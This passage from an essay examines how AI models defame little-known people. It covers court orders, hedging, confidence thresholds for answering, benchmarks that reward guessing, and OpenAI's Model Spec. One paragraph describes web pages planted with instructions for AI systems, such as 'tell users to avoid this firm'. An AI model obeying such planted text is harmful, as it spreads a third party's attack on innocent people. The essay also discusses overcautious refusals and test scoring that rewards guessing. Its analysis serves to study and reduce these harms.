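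A ban lets the company choose how to comply. Google could correct the model, filter out the claims, or stop showing AI Overviews for searches on the publishers' names. The last option is probably the safest for Google, and it would do the publishers little harm. But the order doesn't require Google to keep the helpful warning about the other company. A ban can therefore suppress false claims for years without getting them corrected.

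The Munich order is also narrow, covering only the listed claims as they appeared in AI Overviews in Google's search engine. It may not reach the same claim in an answer from the Gemini chatbot, and it does not bind OpenAI or Microsoft. The court refused to ban the statement that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, because the publishers had not shown that it was false and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. It also refused to ban a more general accusation of selling subscriptions dishonestly, because neither overview contained it and readers could only have inferred it. The order applies beyond Germany because other EU countries have to recognise it. It gave the publishers no compensation.

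The Hamburg order is tied even more closely to a single text. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must make sure Grok no longer claims that taxpayers fund Campact, but the order itself bans the claim as Grok made it in one reply to one user. German courts usually extend such bans to statements that are the same in substance, so the ban would probably also cover slightly different wording. A different accusation would need a new case, as would the same accusation against another organisation on Grok's list.

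When the claim returns, German courts can fine the company only if it was at fault, although carelessness is enough. If Google tested a new version thoroughly and the claim still appeared once in a hundred thousand searches, it might escape a fine. If it released the version without checking, it probably would not. Fault therefore matters again at this stage, but the company can no longer argue that it did not know about the accusation.

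The court does not monitor Google's answers, so somebody else also has to notice if the claim returns. Suppose a later version makes a banned claim in 2 per cent of its overviews. If the publishers search once a month, and the answers are independent, they have a 22 per cent chance of seeing it within a year. With twenty searches a month, the chance rises to 99 per cent. A publishing house can assign someone to run the searches and save dated copies of the results. For a very small firm, repeating the searches for years may be the hardest part of keeping a ban effective.

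## How a model should express doubt about little-known people and organisations

Corrections, lawsuits and court orders all come after a model has made a false claim. A plumber or a small charity would be better off if the model had never made the claim, or had shown how little information it had. A model can express doubt in several ways, but some do nothing for the person described.

### Calibration, hedging, abstention and disclaimers

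Suppose a customer asks whether John Smith, a plumber in Truro, has ever been in trouble with the law, and the model has no reliable information about him. It can abstain by answering "I don't know", or hedge by answering "He was reportedly convicted of fraud", which makes the claim but adds a word that signals doubt. A general disclaimer is a fixed warning that the company shows with every answer.

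Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is measured across many answers, so a well-calibrated model can still give answers that harm people. Suppose a model wrote "there is a 30 per cent chance that he has a fraud conviction" about each of a hundred people, and thirty of them had one. The model would be perfectly calibrated but would have cast suspicion on seventy innocent people.

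A general disclaimer applies equally to the sentence about Smith's conviction and the one about his opening hours, so it gives readers no reason to doubt the conviction more. Judges in the American defamation suits have given such disclaimers different weight.

Warnings inside an answer can be more specific, but ChatGPT included them inconsistently when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners tested it. Phrases such as "as of my last update" sometimes appeared in the first answer but not in later ones, even after the tester logged out and returned to the conversation.

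### Why "reportedly" can do as much harm

Writing that someone was "reportedly" or "allegedly" convicted implies that somebody else has made that claim. If the model made up the conviction, the hedge adds a second false claim that makes the first more believable.

A small doubt is also enough to change many decisions. Suppose a landlord slightly prefers Smith to another applicant and values the difference at £100. If a dishonest tenant would cost her £5,000, she should choose the other applicant once she thinks there is more than a 2 per cent chance that Smith is dishonest. "Was convicted", "was reportedly convicted" and "may have been convicted" all raise her estimate above 2 per cent, so Smith loses the flat in each case.

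For some facts, a vaguer answer is a good way to hedge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". The vaguer answer is more likely to be true and does no harm. An accusation, however, is harmful even when it is vague. "He has had some legal problems" is more likely to be true than "He was convicted of fraud", but readers may imagine something worse than fraud.

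Critics of hedging also argue that readers ignore it. The evidence is limited but suggests they are right. One of Wolf River Electric's customers cancelled even after the chief executive had denied the claim in Google's summary, and a word like "reportedly" is unlikely to do more than a full denial from the firm. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes an "accuracy paradox", in which people check a model's answers less as the answers get better, and so become more likely to believe the errors that remain. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how readers respond to hedges, but it suggests that the problem will grow as models improve.

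Doubt is more useful when it gives the reader something to check. For example, "The court's website lists a 2019 fine for a John Smith of Truro" includes a source and a date. If the model has no such source for an accusation, it should not make one.

### When to answer

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that also works as a rule for when to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the test demands. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

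p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only when this expression is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t.

| Claim | t | Points lost if wrong | Model's confidence | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith started his business in 1998 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | +0.2, so answer |
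| Smith started his business in 1998 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% | −0.2, so abstain |
| Smith has a fraud conviction | 0.99 | 99 | 90% | −9.0, so abstain |
| Smith has a fraud conviction | 0.99 | 99 | 99.5% | +0.5, so answer |

The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 1. It is 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper's figure of 2 is a mistake), 9 at 0.9 and 999 at 0.999.

The threshold should apply to each claim separately, so a model can give the year Smith started his business and decline to say whether he has a conviction. "He has no convictions" is also a claim. If one person in fifty has a conviction, a model that has no information about Smith can be 98 per cent sure that he has none. Saying so would not hurt Smith, but a customer might assume the model had checked and hire a fraudster. The model should report what it looked for and what it found, and leave out guesses based on averages.

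The rule depends on the model's confidence being well calibrated. Suppose a model gives its accusations 99.5 per cent confidence but only 90 per cent of them are true. At the stated confidence, each accusation would gain half a point on average, but each actually loses nine. Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 checked claims without a mistake, and a developer is unlikely to have 300 verified accusations against little-known people to test with. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, one in every hundred accusations it made with 99 per cent confidence would be false. A model should therefore accuse someone of a crime only when it can cite a source that the reader can open, however high its confidence.

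### Who should set the threshold

The penalty t/(1 − t) is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. Setting t to 0.99 for accusations of crime means judging that one false accusation does as much harm as 99 true ones do good, and no experiment can settle whether that is the right number.

No one directly involved is well placed to choose the threshold. The customer who asks about Smith suffers little of the harm if the answer is false. Smith would want a threshold so high that even true reports never appeared. The company earns money from a product that answers questions. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the product and its users. For tests, they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, provided the instructions state them.

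An arbitrary confidence threshold is good enough for a test but not for answers about real people. A sensible arrangement would have the developer set and publish a threshold for each type of claim, and let regulators require a minimum for accusations of crime or abuse. A business that builds on the model, such as a recruiter, could raise the threshold but not lower it. According to Li and colleagues, Sweden's data protection authority already suggests confidence thresholds, along with retrieval and human review, as measures against false output.

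### Tests that reward guessing

Developers may have little reason to train models this way, because the tests they compete on reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up material.

Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The cautious one abstains on the other 40, and the bold one guesses and gets 4 of them right. If only right answers count, the bold model wins by 64 to 60. If each wrong answer also loses a point, which is the penalty at t = 0.5, the cautious model wins by 60 to 28. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine already deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to.

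Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests instead of adding more tests of honesty, since a model that did well on the new tests would still fall behind on the old ones. Their argument is persuasive, but they acknowledge that their scheme does not distinguish between small and large errors. A single threshold penalises a wrong birthday as heavily as a false claim that someone was convicted of murder, so a test about people would need at least two thresholds.

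Some newer tests look at more than right answers. One counts "Unsure" answers separately from errors, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" to more than half of its questions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the company's own rules of behaviour, which cover honesty and factuality.

### Four methods and their results

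The most direct method is to train a model to say that it doesn't know. The table shows results for Google's PaLM 2-S, from the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues described earlier, and for Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos results rest on the assumption that every answer that was neither wrong nor "Unsure" was right. The two models took different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable.

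| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, ordinary fine-tuning | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43% |
| PaLM 2-S, taught to decline | 36% | 22% | 41% | 62% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 33% | 12% | 55% | 73% |

After learning to decline, PaLM 2-S stopped answering roughly one in six of the questions it could have got right, but it also avoided more than half of its errors. Under the scoring rule, this improves the score for any t above about 0.16. The published figures for Mythos do not show how many of the "Unsure" questions it would have got right by guessing.

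The last column of the table also gives the highest t at which the model's total score stays above zero. All of the figures are well below 0.99. A model can be more selective about accusations than about general knowledge, but training it to decline ordinary questions does not by itself make its accusations safe.

Another method matches the model's wording to its confidence. The developer trains the model to output a probability with each answer and penalises it by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is q and it outputs p, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence increases the average penalty. The developer can then link ranges of probability to words such as "probably".

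Stated probabilities often sound odd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." They prefer "behavioural calibration", in which the model gives the most useful answer that meets a set confidence threshold and otherwise abstains. Testers can check this without seeing probabilities, by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models behave this way. Behavioural calibration is the better approach for accusations, because even a well-calibrated "possibly" still shows the reader the accusation.

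Developers can also have the model answer the same question several times in separate conversations and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that detect errors this way. The method should work well for arbitrary details. If a model picks a birthday at random, three answers will agree only about once in 133,000 attempts. DeepSeek's model gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

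Agreement between answers is weaker evidence for an accusation, because a model that guesses tends to pick something typical. If it chooses fraud in seven out of ten invented stories about tradespeople, fraud will appear in all five of five answers 17 per cent of the time. A model that confuses two people can be even more consistent, since its weights may firmly link a name to somebody else's conviction. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation does not replace asking again in a new one, since a model may just repeat its claim, as ChatGPT did to the Canadian regulators.

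The best published results about people come from searching the web before answering, in OpenAI's biography test of GPT-5-Thinking. With browsing, the model's error rate on biographies was 1.0 per cent, which just meets the 0.99 threshold on average. Browsing helped less on questions about concepts and relationships, such as how Edison got on with Tesla, where the error rate fell from 1.1 to 0.7 per cent. The biography test covered only notable people and counted claims of every kind, most of them harmless. OpenAI's figures also do not show how many true facts the model left out.

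Search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing useful, a test that counts only right answers still rewards a guess. Searches for little-known people will often find nothing useful.

### A sequence for unfamiliar names

A model that can search could handle a question about an unfamiliar name in five steps:

1. Work out which person or firm the user means, and ask if it is unclear.
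2. Look for sources, and check that each one is about that person or firm.
3. Attribute every serious claim to a named source, and keep to what the source establishes.
4. If the user asked about something and the search did not find it, state that.
5. Add no guess, including details that are merely typical of such people.

The order matters because a model can be sure of a fact and still attach it to the wrong person. It may be 99.9 per cent sure that the John Smith in a newspaper report went to prison but only 80 per cent sure that he is the plumber. Its confidence that the plumber went to prison is therefore about 80 per cent, far below 99 per cent. Kalai and colleagues note a similar limit in their theory, which cannot be used to judge an answer when the question's meaning depends on something the user left out.

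Suppose the customer asks whether John Smith of Truro has a criminal record, and the search finds his business listing and a court report about a John Smith of a different age in another county. A good answer would be: "I found a business listing for a plumber of that name in Truro. I found no report of a conviction that I can link to him. Several people have this name." It should leave out the other man's conviction, because many readers would associate it with the plumber. It should also not say "he has no criminal record", because a web search cannot establish that.

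Suppose a potential client asks whether Penhallow Tuck, the invented accounting firm from an earlier example, is trustworthy, and the only independent page about the firm is an anonymous review that calls the partners thieves. The model could answer that the firm's website describes a three-person practice, that the only other page it found is an anonymous negative review, and that this is too little to judge by. It could link to the review without repeating the accusation, and suggest checking a professional register.

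A single web page deserves little weight because anybody can publish one. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, most answers that used a planted page included no warning. A hostile page might also contain instructions for AI systems, such as "tell users to avoid this firm". Under OpenAI's rules, web pages have no authority to instruct a model by default, but the model still has to decide whether to believe the page's claims.

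If the person has been convicted, the model should say so plainly. Suppose a builder went to prison in 2024 for defrauding customers, and both a regional newspaper and a published judgment confirm it. The model should give the offence, the date and the sentence, with links to both sources. Writing "reportedly" would make a proven fact look like a rumour. The model should also check for an appeal, and should not give a number of victims unless a source does. In Sergii Grybniak's case, stating precisely who had decided what would have prevented the false claim that a court had found fraud.

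Some questions assume that an accusation is true. A user might ask "Why did John Smith go to prison?" about a plumber in Truro when the model's search finds no report of a prison sentence. The model should say in its first sentence that it found no such report. If it goes straight to the reasons, it will have to invent them.

### What OpenAI's published rules require

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours in the first version. In the February 2025 version, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it was a guideline, which ranks below user-level rules such as "Do not lie".

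OpenAI (2025) explains in the October 2025 version that a user has to override a user-level rule explicitly, whereas context alone can override a guideline. Asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a recruiter who asks for a one-line summary of each applicant might unintentionally override a guideline about uncertainty, even though doubt matters a great deal in hiring.

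The October 2025 version also lists sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors a model might make. Its remedies include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its models do not yet fully follow the rules.

The Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users. The person an answer describes has no place in this ranking. That is understandable, since Smith is not part of the conversation, but it means he depends entirely on the rules OpenAI writes on his behalf.

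Two updates to OpenAI's Model Spec in 2026 were helpful. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that on 29 October the company reorganised the whole document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who would include a plumber whom a customer asks the model about.

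In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. He also reports that the description of the highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. This protects people from leaks of true facts, but it may not cover an invented conviction, which exposes nothing private.

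He contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue. The test of either approach is how often the model falsely accuses little-known people, and neither company appears to have published that figure.

Commercial pressure can also discourage caution. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", citing feedback from users. OpenAI reported that the update also made answers more accurate. Cutting routine caveats may well be an improvement, because readers learn to skip warnings that appear everywhere. But the feedback comes from the people who ask the questions, and Smith can't give any when someone else receives an answer about him that leaves out a doubt.

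### What caution costs

A model that abstains too often can harm the people it is meant to protect, as ChatGPT's name filter did when it blocked answers about Jonathan Turley. The loss of one right answer in six in the PaLM experiment is also substantial. The best response is to reserve the high confidence threshold for serious accusations. If a model must be 99 per cent confident to call Smith a fraudster but only 50 per cent confident to give the year he started his business, customers can still find him.

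A model that tries to abstain can also end up making a false claim. For example, when asked about a brand that Ahrefs had invented, Claude said the brand did not exist. That happened to be nearly true of a made-up company, but the same answer about a real two-person firm would send its customers elsewhere. "I found nothing about this firm" would have been accurate in both cases.

A harder objection is that caution hides real wrongdoing. If a calibrated model withholds a hundred accusations that it considers 90 per cent likely, it spares ten innocent people but conceals ninety true reports from customers who might have wanted them. At t = 0.99, the model should still withhold them under the rule, because the ten false accusations would lose 990 points and the ninety true ones would earn only 90. Someone choosing a childminder could reasonably reject that weighting.

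For little-known people, though, a model that relies on its weights hides much less true information by withholding accusations. BLOOM was right only about a quarter of the time on thinly documented facts. Newer models do better, but if accusations were as unreliable as BLOOM's answers, withholding a hundred of them would spare about seventy-five people a false accusation and hide about twenty-five true reports. Users can still find well-documented wrongdoing through search, with a source attached.

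If a model leaves out wrongdoing that is poorly documented, users lose some true warnings, such as the first complaint against a builder who later turns out to have cheated dozens of people. The model cannot distinguish that complaint from one invented by a rival, but its answer can mention that an unverified complaint exists and where to read it. For a childminder or a care home, the answer can also link to the official register or inspection report, which is better evidence than anything in the model's weights.
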